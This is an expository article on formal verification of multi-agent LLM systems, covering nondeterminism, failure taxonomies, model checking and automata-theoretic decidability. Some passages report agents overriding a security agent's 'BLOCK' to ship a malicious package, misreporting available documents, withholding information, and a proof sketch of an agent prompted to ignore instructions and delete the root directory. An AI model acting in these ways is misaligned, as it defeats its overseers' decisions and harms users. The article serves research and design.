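# Formal models of multi-agent systems built from large language models

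## What these systems are and why they are hard to analyse

A multi-agent system built from large language models (LLMs) is a group of programs, called agents, that each use an LLM and work on tasks by exchanging messages, calling tools and changing shared data. An LLM is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build these systems for software engineering, scientific simulation, drug discovery and general computer work, hoping that several agents can divide a job, work in parallel and check one another. However, the result then depends on the order in which the agents act and on what information each has when it acts, and a developer who tests each agent alone learns little about either.

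Engineers of computer networks and parallel programs met this difficulty decades ago and developed formal models to deal with it. A formal model describes a system simply enough that a person or a program can prove things about all the system's possible runs. Researchers have begun to apply these models to language-model agents, and how well they fit depends on how an agent works.

### From one agent to several

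Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, describe an agent in practical terms as a language model with access to tools, meaning software interfaces, outside services or computing resources through which it can act and observe. The model itself only turns text into text. An ordinary program around it, often called the harness, does the rest in a loop:

1. The harness assembles the context: the standing instructions (the prompt), the task, earlier messages and the results of earlier actions.
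2. It sends the context to the model, which returns new text.
3. If that text contains a request for a tool, such as "run the tests", the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context.
4. The loop starts again, until the model's output signals the end or the harness reaches a limit.

The model keeps nothing between calls. An agent can "remember" only what is in its context, which has a maximum length, or in a file it can read. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent in almost the same terms, but with a vocabulary closer to formal models, in which the prompt is the initial state, the conversation so far is the state, and tool use is the action.

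One example is a system of three agents that share a repository, which stores a software project's files and their past versions. A user asks for a password-reset page. The planner splits the request into tasks and writes them into a plan file. The coder reads the plan, edits the program and runs the tests. The reviewer reads the change, corrects small mistakes directly in the file, and approves the change or sends it back. The planner is also an orchestrator, because it hands out the work and collects the results.

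A multi-agent LLM system consists of two or more agents, each driven by a language model, that affect one another through messages, tools or shared data. Cemri and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a designer has arranged for the agents to interact. The first definition is wider because it also covers two agents that never exchange a message but edit the same file, and these can seriously damage each other's work. Miehling and colleagues argue in a position paper that feedback between agents, and between agents and their surroundings, can produce behaviour in the whole system that no component has by itself.

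### Where the unpredictability comes from

Some of the randomness in these systems comes from the language model alone. The harness normally picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same context can lead to different texts. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the harness always picks the most likely token, so the output should be a fixed function of the input.

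In practice, a language model can give different outputs for the same input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes this to rounding and changes in batch size. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor splits up long sums. Batch size depends on the server's load, which no single user can see or control. The last digits of the probabilities therefore shift from moment to moment, and occasionally two tokens with nearly equal probabilities swap rank.

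To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; at the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds without them took 55 seconds with them and 42 with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same idea into SGLang, a widely available server program. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, instead propose changing the numerical precision,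 by storing a model's weights in 16-bit numbers while computing in 32-bit ones.

The difference between the two birthplaces hardly matters to a reader of biographies, but a changed token can lead an agent to make a different tool call, and everything after it builds on that call's result. Even perfectly repeatable inference would not make a team of agents repeatable, because each output would be a fixed function of its context, but the contexts would still depend on which agent acted first.

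Natural language also makes these systems hard to analyse. In a conventional network protocol, a message has a fixed form and the receiving program has one prescribed reaction to it. When the reviewer in the example writes "looks fine apart from the expiry check", nothing determines whether that is an approval. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports an earlier classification of what can go wrong when one agent hands information to another: missing data, drifting references, corrupted signals and gaps in capability. Even a clear message may have no effect. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded a software-release task in which the security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but nothing in the system enforced that decision and the release agent shipped the package anyway.

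Agents also see only part of the available information. The coder sees the plan and the files it has opened, but not the planner's conversation with the user. Shekkizhar and colleagues studied this in more than 2,500 runs in which every agent had its own sealed container, with private documents and credentials, and acted for a different person or organisation. Agents that could look up their peers in a directory often contacted none of them unless the task text named a document that a peer held. Some final reports listed documents as "not provided" when another agent had them but had not been asked. No agent in any run went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim.

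Concurrency, the overlap of several agents' work in time, can also cause errors when the agents share data. Suppose the coder and the reviewer both open version 1 of the password-reset file. The coder adds a check that old reset links expire, and saves. The reviewer, still working from version 1, fixes a spelling mistake and saves the whole file. This erases the expiry check, although each agent did its own job correctly. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which also measures the overhead of coordination in such teams, points out that networked computers have the same problems of stale information and overwritten work. It lists four properties that the two kinds of system share: their members have only local information, communicate by messages, work at the same time, and can fail. The paper concedes that the match is imperfect, because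 classical theory usually assumes well-defined faults, such as a machine that stops responding, whereas a language model's faults can lie in the meaning of what it writes and occur with some probability.

Finally, the language model's output determines which tool runs, who receives a message and when the work stops, whereas in a conventional program the programmer writes out every branch. Designers can limit this by fixing the sequence of roles. Cemri and colleagues left the sequence open in a system they built on the AppWorld benchmark, which had one supervisor and an agent for each online service. Its runs often ended too early, and the researchers suggest the lack of a predefined workflow as a possible reason.

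### Counting the orders and the states

Suppose each agent in the example takes four steps. The planner reads the request, writes the plan, reads the reviewer's notes and updates the plan. The coder reads the plan, reads the program file, writes it and asks for a review. The reviewer reads the plan, reads the file, writes a correction and approves. If no agent waits for another, the twelve steps can happen in any order that keeps each agent's own steps in sequence. Each such order is called an interleaving.

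Twelve distinct steps have 12! = 479,001,600 orders. Any set of positions for the planner's four steps appears in that total 4! = 24 times, once for each arrangement of those steps, and only one arrangement is the right one. The same holds for the coder and the reviewer. The number of interleavings is therefore

12! / (4!)³ = 479,001,600 / 13,824 = 34,650.

A fourth agent with four steps raises the number of possible orders to 16!/(4!)⁴ = 63,063,000. Most of these orders are harmless, but a hundred test runs cover at most a hundred of them, and timing on any one machine makes some orders more likely than others. The order in which the expiry check is lost may therefore not occur until the system is in use. Rules that make agents wait for one another reduce the number of orders. If each agent starts only after the previous one has finished, only one order remains, but the agents no longer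 work in parallel.

The number of possible states also multiplies with each added component. A joint state consists of every agent's position and the contents of the shared data. An agent with four steps has five positions, from "not started" to "finished", so three agents have 5³ = 125 joint positions and ten have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. If the three agents share three files, each untouched, changed or approved, there are 125 × 27 = 3,375 joint states. A lock that is either free or held by one of the three agents raises the total to 13,500. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion".

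In conventional programs, different orders of steps pass through the same states. All 34,650 interleavings share the same 125 joint positions, and a search can skip any position it has already visited. This saving largely disappears with language-model agents, because a context records what the agent saw in the order it saw it. Two orders that leave the repository in the same state can leave the agents with different contexts, which may lead to different next steps. There are also too many possible contexts to search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of only 1,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. If the agents' memory is unbounded, no general algorithm exists for answering some questions about them.

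### The failures that researchers have recorded

The usual reference for how these systems fail in practice is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues. They collected 1,642 traces (full records of runs) from seven open-source systems. ChatDev, MetaGPT and HyperAgent write software, the first two by imitating software companies. The AppWorld system operates simulated online services, AG2 was given mathematics problems and general test questions, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the system, but the tasks differed, so the rates can't be used to rank the systems.

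Six experts developed the categories by reading 150 traces from five of the systems, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and noting failures without a list fixed in advance. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round until they agreed well. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, reached 0.88. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 language model to label the full collection. It had a kappa of 0.77 against human labels and found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, so the published shares include some labelling error.

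| Class | Share of recorded failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps 15.7%; unaware of when to stop 12.4%; disobeying the task 11.8%; losing conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the role 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.35% | Action does not match reasoning 13.2%; task derailment 7.4%; failing to ask for clarification 6.8%; conversation reset 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
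| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification 9.1%; missing or incomplete verification 8.2%; premature termination 6.2% |

Each class total is the sum of its individual modes. One run can contain several failures, and all fourteen modes add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the percentages must be shares of the failures found rather than of the runs. Other sources give different figures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems (2026)*, for example, attributes to MAST shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% from a set of just over 200 traces.

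For formal modelling, the most useful finding in the table is that some failures concern the order or ending of steps, regardless of the content of the work. Repeated steps, missed stopping conditions, premature termination and conversation resets total 36.5%, and a designer can at least partly express rules against them in terms of events. Rules about who acts when do not cover failures of content, such as disobeying the task or verifying it incorrectly.

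Cemri and colleagues argue that much of the trouble comes from system design rather than from the language models. Their evidence is two experiments on ChatDev that left the underlying model unchanged. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on a set of 32 programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%, and a workflow that ended only when a designated agent confirmed that all reviews were satisfied raised it to 40.6%. These are gains of only three and five programs over the original, so the evidence is suggestive but weak.

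The pooled shares also partly reflect which models produced the traces. These were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The 200 runs with CodeLlama averaged about 6.9 labelled failures each, against 2.5 for the 200 runs with Qwen. A later joint analysis, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied the taxonomy to 310 runs on tasks in operating computer services. Cemri, Pan and Stoica report an average of 2.6 failure modes per run with Gemini-3-Flash and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B.

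Shekkizhar and colleagues ran models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and still found twenty kinds of failure. Their study describes which failures occur but not how often, so it does not show whether failures have become rarer. Each model ran only in a harness suited to it, which makes the effects of the model and the harness hard to separate.

### The basic concepts of formal methods

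Formal methods are techniques for proving statements about programs and machines. Most start from a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one or more initial states, and the steps between states. In the example, a state might consist of the three agents' positions, the version number of the file, and the version that the reviewer last approved. A trace, in the formal sense, is the sequence of observable events in one run, such as "coder reads version 1, reviewer approves version 1, coder writes version 2, version 2 goes live".

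That trace breaks a rule the user would surely want: no version goes live unless the reviewer has approved that same version. The rule is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens, and a finite trace can refute it. "Every request for review eventually receives an answer" is a liveness property, a statement that something good eventually happens. No finite trace can refute it, because the answer could still come after the trace ends. Designers need liveness properties as well, because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property of this kind.

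A deadlock is a state in which agents wait for one another and none can proceed. For example, the coder waits for the planner to answer a question, the planner waits for the reviewer's notes, and the reviewer waits for the coder's change. From outside, a deadlock can look like slow work. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that current software for communication between agents cannot distinguish a pending request from a deadlock. They also found that lead agents routinely submitted their results before receiving replies from the peers they had asked.

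Temporal logic makes such statements exact. In its most common form, linear temporal logic, G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". If *live* is true when a version goes live and *approved* is true when the reviewer has approved that version, then G(*live* → *approved*) is the safety property above, and G(*request* → F *answer*) is the liveness property. Other temporal logics can express branching futures or probabilities.

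*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, applies these logics to an agent's plan, defined as a finite sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ). Verifying a plan means determining whether it satisfies a formula φ, written π ⊨ φ. Because the sequence is finite, "eventually" means "by the end", so a completed plan can violate F *answer*. The survey uses "safety property" for any such formula φ, which is broader than the classical usage.

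Model checking is the automatic search of all reachable states of a formal model for a violation of a stated property. The checker starts from the initial states, follows every possible step and records the states it has visited. For a safety property or a deadlock, it searches for a bad state. For a liveness property, it searches for an infinite run in which the required event never happens, such as an endless cycle of rejection and revision between reviewer and coder. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, the trace that leads to the violation. Developers often value the counterexample most because it shows them the exact order of steps to guard against.

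State explosion limits all this, and the remedy is abstraction, which maps the many real states to a few states of the formal model. The model might represent the contents of the password-reset file as "untested", "failing" or "passing", and the reviewer's message as "approve", "reject" or "unclear". If every trace of the running agents has a counterpart in the model, a property called conformance, then a safety proof for the model also holds for the real system. The model may also allow runs that cannot happen in the real system, in which case some counterexamples are false alarms. If the model leaves out something the agents can do, the proof does not cover that behaviour.

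For this reason, many formal models cover only the coordination layer, the rules on which agents may send, wait, lock or decide, and not what the language models write. These rules must still be stated correctly, because a checker can prove a mistranslated rule without detecting the mistake. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

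### Two ways to represent a call to the language model

A formal model needs a step that represents the language model producing an output. This step can be a nondeterministic choice, which lists the possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. After the reviewer reads the file, for example, the possible outcomes are "approve", "reject" and "unclear", and the checker explores all three. If the list of outcomes is complete, a proof that no unapproved version goes live holds regardless of how good the reviewer's judgement is or which language model is used. It holds even if an attacker has planted text in the repository to steer the reviewer, as long as the reviewer's output is still one of the three outcomes.

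This cautious representation does not distinguish likely outcomes from very unlikely ones. When the modeller checks whether the page will eventually go live, the checker returns a run in which the reviewer rejects every version forever. To exclude such runs, the modeller has to add a fairness assumption, for instance that a reviewer who is asked again and again approves at some point. The representation also cannot be used to determine frequency, cost or expected duration.

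The other option is a probability distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewer approves with probability 0.7, rejects with probability 0.25 and gives an unclear reply with probability 0.05, and that anything other than approval leads to another round. If the rounds are independent, approval eventually comes with probability 1, after 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 rounds on average, and the chance of no approval after five rounds is 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024. A designer needs figures like these to set a budget or a limit on rounds.

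These results are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them, which have to be measured for a particular language model, prompt and kind of task. The weakest assumption is that rounds are independent, because a rejection stays in the agents' contexts and affects what follows. If the chance of approval starts at 0.7 but falls to 0.2 per round after a first refusal, the chance of no approval after five rounds is 0.3 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.12, about fifty times higher than if it had stayed at 0.7. Such a case is plausible, since repeated steps were the most common failure in MAST.

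A Markov decision process can combine the two representations, with probabilities for the language models' outputs and nondeterministic choice for the order in which the agents act. Suppose the coder's last edit is faulty with probability 0.2 and the reviewer overlooks a fault with probability 0.1. A fault then goes live with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 if the review comes after the last edit, and 0.2 if it comes before. When nobody knows how often each order occurs, the analysis can only show that the probability lies between 0.02 and 0.2. A rule that forces the review to come last brings it down to 0.02.

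## Agents as probabilistic automata

A Markov decision process can represent an agent only if a finite list of states captures everything that affects what the agent does next. Whether such a list exists depends largely on the agent's memory. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) sorts agents by the memory that persists from one step to the next and matches each kind of memory to a class of automata, which are abstract machines that move between states as they read symbols. Theorists have long known which questions about each class an algorithm can always answer, and these results then apply to the matching agents.

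### Controllers and traces

The theory describes the controller, or harness, which has a finite set of control states, some explicit memory and a policy. In these systems, the policy is the language model. At each step, the controller receives a perception, such as a user's message or a tool's result. The policy picks one of the actions the controller permits at that point, and the controller moves to its next state.

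Perceptions come from a finite alphabet Σ and actions from a finite alphabet Γ. If a configuration c consists of the control state and the contents of memory, a run has the form

c₀ a₀ u₀ c₁ a₁ u₁ … cₙ,

with perceptions aᵢ and actions uᵢ. Its trace leaves out the configurations, which an outside observer cannot see: (a₀, u₀)(a₁, u₁) … (aₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁). Several runs can have the same trace, so the probability of a trace is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that produce it. The support is the set of traces with a probability above zero.

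Modeling an agent as a probabilistic automaton separates what it can do from how often it does it. Koohestani and colleagues assume that the policy gives every permitted action a nonzero probability. The set of possible traces then depends only on the controller and its environment, so swapping one language model for another changes the probabilities but not which traces are possible.

*Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling and Semantic Dynamics* (2026) challenges the use of finite alphabets, arguing that a language model has no closed set of action symbols and responds to its whole context at once, whereas an automaton reads one symbol at a time. A harness can partly address this objection by rejecting any output that is not a permitted tool call. The call's arguments are harder to handle because a tool may accept any text. Koohestani and colleagues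 assume that the modeller sorts them into finitely many groups, for instance with one symbol for all invalid inputs. But if "run a shell command" is a single symbol, the automaton cannot distinguish listing a directory from deleting it.

An abstraction α then maps the configurations to a finite set of abstract states. The result is a Markov chain if every uncertain step has known probabilities that depend only on the current state. It is a Markov decision process if the modeller assigns no probabilities to some steps, such as the behaviour of an outside tool.

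### Bounded memory

A regular agent keeps all its persistent information in a fixed number of control states. The paper's example is a flight-booking controller. When a user asks for a flight to London for under $500, the controller fills slots for the destination, date and budget, asks for confirmation and then calls the booking tool. The slots allow 200 destinations, 365 dates and 20 price bands, plus an empty value for each, and a fourth slot records confirmation as yes or no. This gives 201 × 366 × 21 × 2 = 3,089,772 combinations. To check that no booking happens without confirmation, a modeller needs to know only whether each slot is filled, which reduces the total to 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

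The possible traces of such an agent form a regular language, meaning a set of sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. The proof constructs this automaton with one node for each abstract state and an arrow labelled (a, u) wherever some real step takes the agent from one state to another on perception a with action u. A trace can end at any node. Each run of the agent follows a path through the automaton, and each path corresponds to a possible run if the abstraction is exact, meaning that all configurations in the same abstract state permit the same moves.

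The agent's states then form a finite graph, so a search can determine whether the agent can ever reach a given state. An algorithm can also decide whether two regular agents permit exactly the same traces. This lets a developer who has rewritten a controller check whether its possible behaviour has changed.

### The probability of an unconfirmed booking

Koohestani and colleagues suggest bounding the probability that the controller books without confirmation, but give no figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each round of conversation the agent books without confirmation with probability 0.02, obtains confirmation with probability 0.28, and otherwise starts another round. Let p be the probability that the run eventually ends in an unconfirmed booking. Either this happens in the first round, or the agent repeats and faces the same probability again:

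p = 0.02 + 0.70p, so p = 0.02 / 0.30 ≈ 0.067.

The risk is 2% per round but 6.7% per run, because a run lasts 1/0.30 ≈ 3.3 rounds on average. For a larger Markov chain, the checker solves a system of such linear equations, one for each state.

The result is sensitive to the smallest of the three figures. If the true probability of an unconfirmed booking is q and the probability of confirmation stays at 0.28, then p = q/(q + 0.28). This makes p 3.4% when q is 0.01 and 12.5% when q is 0.04. Near 0.02, an error of one percentage point in q changes p by about three points. Because unconfirmed bookings are rare, q is also hard to measure precisely. Ten of them in 500 test rounds would give an estimate of 0.02 with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.011 to 0.036, which corresponds to a range of 3.8% to 11.4% for p.

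When some of a system's probabilities are unknown, the model is a Markov decision process. Suppose the flight-search tool is sometimes slow, but the modeller doesn't know how often. In a slow round, the agent books without confirmation with probability 0.05, obtains confirmation with probability 0.15 and repeats with probability 0.80. The checker computes the lowest and highest values of p over all schedulers, where a scheduler is a rule that decides which rounds are slow. The lowest is 6.7%, when the tool is never slow, and the highest is 0.05/0.20 = 25%, when it is always slow.

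A checker can also obtain the agent's choices by querying the language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that turns each state s into a prompt I(s), sends it to the model f, and parses the reply into an action with a function O, so that the policy is π(s) = O(f(I(s))). The tool explores only the states that these actions can lead to and passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. One test used Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of ice with holes, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of five small open models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because its moves led to only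 four states and any path to the goal crosses at least seven squares.

These models are too small to support many conclusions about current ones, and Gross and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that the method works. The method requires the language model to see only the current state and to give the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt, which the researchers ensured by fixing the random seeds. Running time is also an obstacle. A simplified stock market with 691 reachable states took 678 seconds with Llama 3.2, and DeepSeek-R1 did not finish the same task within five hours.

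### Hidden memory and refinement

Most deployed agents do see their history. Koohestani and colleagues list this among the limitations of their theory: the context window is a bounded memory in its own right, and information in it can affect decisions without appearing in the controller's slots. In the booking example, after one round the context contains the user's remarks about particular flights, and the language model could mistake "that one looks good" for a confirmation. Suppose the figures 0.02 and 0.28 hold only in the first round, and that from the second round on the agent books without confirmation with probability 0.06, obtains confirmation with 0.14 and repeats with 0.80. The risk from the second round on is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, and the risk for the whole run is

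0.02 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.23.

A developer who measured only first rounds would have reported 6.7%.

The paper's exactness condition does not rule out this error, because it requires only that configurations in the same abstract state permit the same moves. A Markov chain also requires those moves to have the same probabilities. Both conditions hold if the harness writes a fresh prompt from the slots in every round, but the second generally fails if it appends the whole conversation. Treating each possible context as a separate state would restore the second condition, but there would be far too many states to search.

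The remedy is refinement, which splits an abstract state that covers too much. Here the modeller would replace the state "round" with "first round" and "later round" and measure each separately. A standard procedure, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, automates part of this work. Suppose the modeller has merged "confirmed" and "unconfirmed" into one state, "ready". The checker finds a trace with an unconfirmed booking, even though the real harness blocks the booking tool until the user confirms. The procedure compares this counterexample with the real system, finds that the system cannot produce it, splits "ready" in two and runs the check again. In a probabilistic model, one trace may be too unlikely to violate a probability bound on its own, so the counterexample may have to be a set of traces.

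Refinement removes false alarms but does not add behaviour that the modeller left out. The probabilities may also become outdated because tools and their surroundings change.

### Stacks and delegated tasks

A context-free agent has a finite controller plus a stack, a memory of unlimited depth in which the agent can read only the top item and must remove it to reach the one below. In the second version of the booking controller, the stack holds tasks, which can be nested to any depth. The controller starts with "plan trip", pushes "check calendar" on top of it, completes that task, removes it and returns to planning.

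If a stands for opening a task and b for closing one, each sequence aⁿbⁿ consists of n openings followed by n closings. A finite automaton cannot recognise the language of these sequences, because it would need a different state for every n. A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, recognises it by adding an item to the stack for each a and removing one for each b. The proof for the whole class builds a pushdown automaton that performs the same stack operations as the agent. The languages that pushdown automata recognise are called context-free.

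An algorithm can still decide reachability. *Pushdown flow analysis with abstract garbage collection* (2014) gives the standard argument, which converts the automaton into a grammar, a set of rewriting rules that generates the same sequences. The algorithm marks the terminal symbols, then marks any symbol that a rule can turn entirely into marked ones, repeating this step until nothing changes. If the start symbol is marked, the grammar generates at least one sequence. To check a rule such as "no booking without confirmation", the algorithm combines the agent's automaton with a finite automaton for the forbidden traces. The result is also context-free, so the same test shows whether the agent permits any forbidden trace. However, no algorithm can always decide whether two context-free agents permit the same traces.

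Probabilities become harder to calculate because the equations are no longer linear. Suppose each task finishes with probability 0.4 or opens two more tasks with probability 0.6, and let x be the probability that a task and everything it opens eventually finish. Then x = 0.4 + 0.6x², since both new tasks must finish. The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller one is the correct probability, so one run in three never stops delegating. Koohestani and colleagues warn that a stack does not guarantee termination, which needs separate assumptions such as a limit on retries.

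### Unlimited stores

The third booking controller can write notes, files or database entries without limit and reread any of them later. Such an agent is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with a finite controller and an endless tape) can. Its possible traces form a recursively enumerable language, so a program can list them by simulating every run for one step, then for two steps, and so on. Every possible trace eventually appears, but someone waiting for an impossible one may never learn that it is impossible.

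For the converse, the paper has an agent simulate an arbitrary Turing machine in its store and concludes that every recursively enumerable language is the trace language of some agent. This is slightly too strong if partial runs count as traces, because every prefix of a trace is then also a trace, and many recursively enumerable languages are not closed under prefixes. The main consequence still holds, which is that no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it takes a forbidden action. An agent can simulate a Turing machine and take the forbidden action exactly when the machine halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

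| Class | Persistent memory | Example | Is reachability decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Fixed number of control states | Rule-based workflow | Yes |
| Context-free | Finite control and one stack | Manager and workers with nested tasks | Yes |
| Turing-complete | Unlimited store, freely readable and writable | Auto-GPT-style agent with files | No, in general |

Agents built with the same software framework can belong to different classes. Koohestani and colleagues place a ReAct loop, in which the language model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, in the regular class if it rereads only a fixed window of its history, and in the Turing-complete class if it can collect and reread notes without limit. They recommend choosing the weakest class that can do the job. Current designs often use a stronger class than the job needs. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey,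 describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and rereading. Such a loop makes an agent Turing-complete if its storage is unlimited.

In *Computability of Agentic Systems*, Viriyasuthee (2026) arrives at a similar hierarchy by studying an agent with a finite context that moves around a graph of tasks. A language model with a finite context and deterministic output is equivalent to a finite-state machine. Adding nested tasks, each with a limited number of subtasks, gives a pushdown automaton. Viriyasuthee places ReAct at this level by representing its steps as nested tasks, whereas Koohestani and colleagues classify an agent by what it can reread.

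The two papers also differ on what an unlimited store adds. An agent with a finite context can form only finitely many different queries, so it can reach only finitely many entries by name. Viriyasuthee therefore finds that retrieval makes an agent Turing-complete only if the system itself keeps track of a position, so that the agent can ask for something like "the next entry". A file that the agent can step through line by line meets this condition, but common retrieval systems don't, because they search by a query built from the current context.

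### Several agents together

Regular agents running in parallel form a system that is also regular, as long as the scheduler that chooses which agent acts next keeps only a finite amount of information. Each added agent multiplies the number of joint states, but the total remains finite.

Agents with finite memories are Turing-complete as a team if they share a store without a size limit and reads and writes happen one at a time. Their joint control acts as a Turing machine's controller, and the store acts as its tape. An example is a planner, a coder and a reviewer that share an unlimited repository.

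Koohestani and colleagues further claim that context-free agents stay context-free when composed, as long as each has its own stack and the scheduler is finite. This is false in general. Suppose the first agent produces aⁿbⁿ, opening n tasks and then closing them, and the second produces cᵐdᵐ in the same way. A scheduler that may choose either agent at every step permits the trace aⁿcᵐbⁿdᵐ, in which both agents open all their tasks before either closes one. If the language of all interleavings were context-free, the part of it with a's first, then c's, then b's, then d's would also be context-free, because restricting a context-free language to a regular pattern keeps it context-free. But that part consists of exactly the traces aⁿcᵐbⁿdᵐ, which do not form a context-free language.

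That part is not context-free, as the pumping lemma shows. According to this lemma, every context-free language has a length k such that any longer sequence in it contains a stretch of at most k symbols with one or two pieces that can be repeated any number of times, or removed, and the resulting sequence is still in the language. In aᵏcᵏbᵏdᵏ, a stretch of k symbols touches at most two neighbouring blocks, so it cannot contain both a's and b's or both c's and d's. Repeating the pieces therefore changes the number of openings without changing the number of matching closings, or the reverse. If partial runs also count, the number of closings need only be at most the number of openings, and the argument still works.

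This mistake has little practical effect when agents never affect one another, since a checker can analyse each one alone. It is serious when they synchronise, because two agents with a stack each can then be Turing-complete as a pair. One stack holds the symbols to the left of a Turing machine's reading head, and the other holds those to the right. To move the head, one agent removes a symbol from its stack and passes it to the other, which adds it to its own. A shared variable with finitely many values is enough to pass the symbols.

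In *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable*, Ramalingam (2000) proved the corresponding result for concurrent programs, that no analysis can track both call stacks and synchronisation exactly, even for the simplest problems. In *Context-Bounded Model Checking of Concurrent Software*, Qadeer and Rehof (2004) likewise state that checking safety is decidable for one thread (a sequence of steps that can run alongside others) with an unlimited stack, but undecidable for several. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that interleaving, shared memory and the atomicity of steps need a more detailed treatment than they give.

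Even finite agents without a shared store or stacks can reach the same power through their messages. Brand and Zafiropulo (1983), in *On Communicating Finite-State Machines*, studied finite-state processes connected by queues of unlimited length that deliver messages in order. In one example, a user process sends a request just as the server process sends an alarm. Both messages arrive, and each process then waits for a message that the other will never send. No algorithm can decide for every such protocol whether a deadlock is possible, because the queues can hold the contents of a Turing machine's tape.

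Whether the problem is solvable also depends on the number of processes. Brand and Zafiropulo showed that it is solvable if every queue has a fixed limit, or if there are two processes and only one queue is unlimited. With three or more processes, a single unlimited queue makes it unsolvable in general, because a third process can relay information around the queue. No algorithm can therefore fully analyze every team of three agents with unlimited inboxes, which is one reason model-checked protocols for agents cap their queues.

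### The halting problem as an argument against prediction

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, draws a much stronger conclusion from these results. It claims that predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, so nobody can quantify the agent's risk in advance. The proof assumes that some verifier can always make this prediction correctly. For any Turing machine M and input w, the proof constructs an agent whose prompt tells it to ignore all other instructions, simulate M on w, and delete the system's root directory if and only if M halts. Applying the verifier to this agent would determine whether M halts on w, so no such verifier can exist.

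The construction needs an agent that can simulate any Turing machine for any length of time without a mistake. A language model with a finite context cannot do this alone, and one with unlimited storage would still have to copy every symbol correctly. The theorem also rules out only a single verifier that works for all agents. Properties of one particular agent, or of a class of agents with bounded memory, may still be provable, and the risk calculation above remains possible for them. A harness that has no deletion tool also prevents the deletion whatever the model outputs.

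Shi and colleagues make a better point about actions that the rules allow. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, and a fixed permission covers both. This difficulty comes from what the text means, and it would remain even if every agent had a finite memory. Others have looked for limits in running time. Sikka and Sikka (2025) do this for single language models in *Hallucination Stations*, but they concede that several models together can do more.

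### What limits restore and what they cost

A limit on steps turns an undecidable question into a finite search, but the answer covers only runs up to that limit. If the booking controller must stop after five rounds, the probability of an unconfirmed booking falls from 6.7% to 0.067 × (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 5.5%, but 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of runs end without any booking or confirmation. Limits on tokens have the same effect, because an agent that can read and write only a fixed amount of text has finitely many possible runs.

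A storage quota makes the set of states finite without limiting the number of steps. There are usually still too many states to search, so the modeller needs an abstraction, which can introduce errors.

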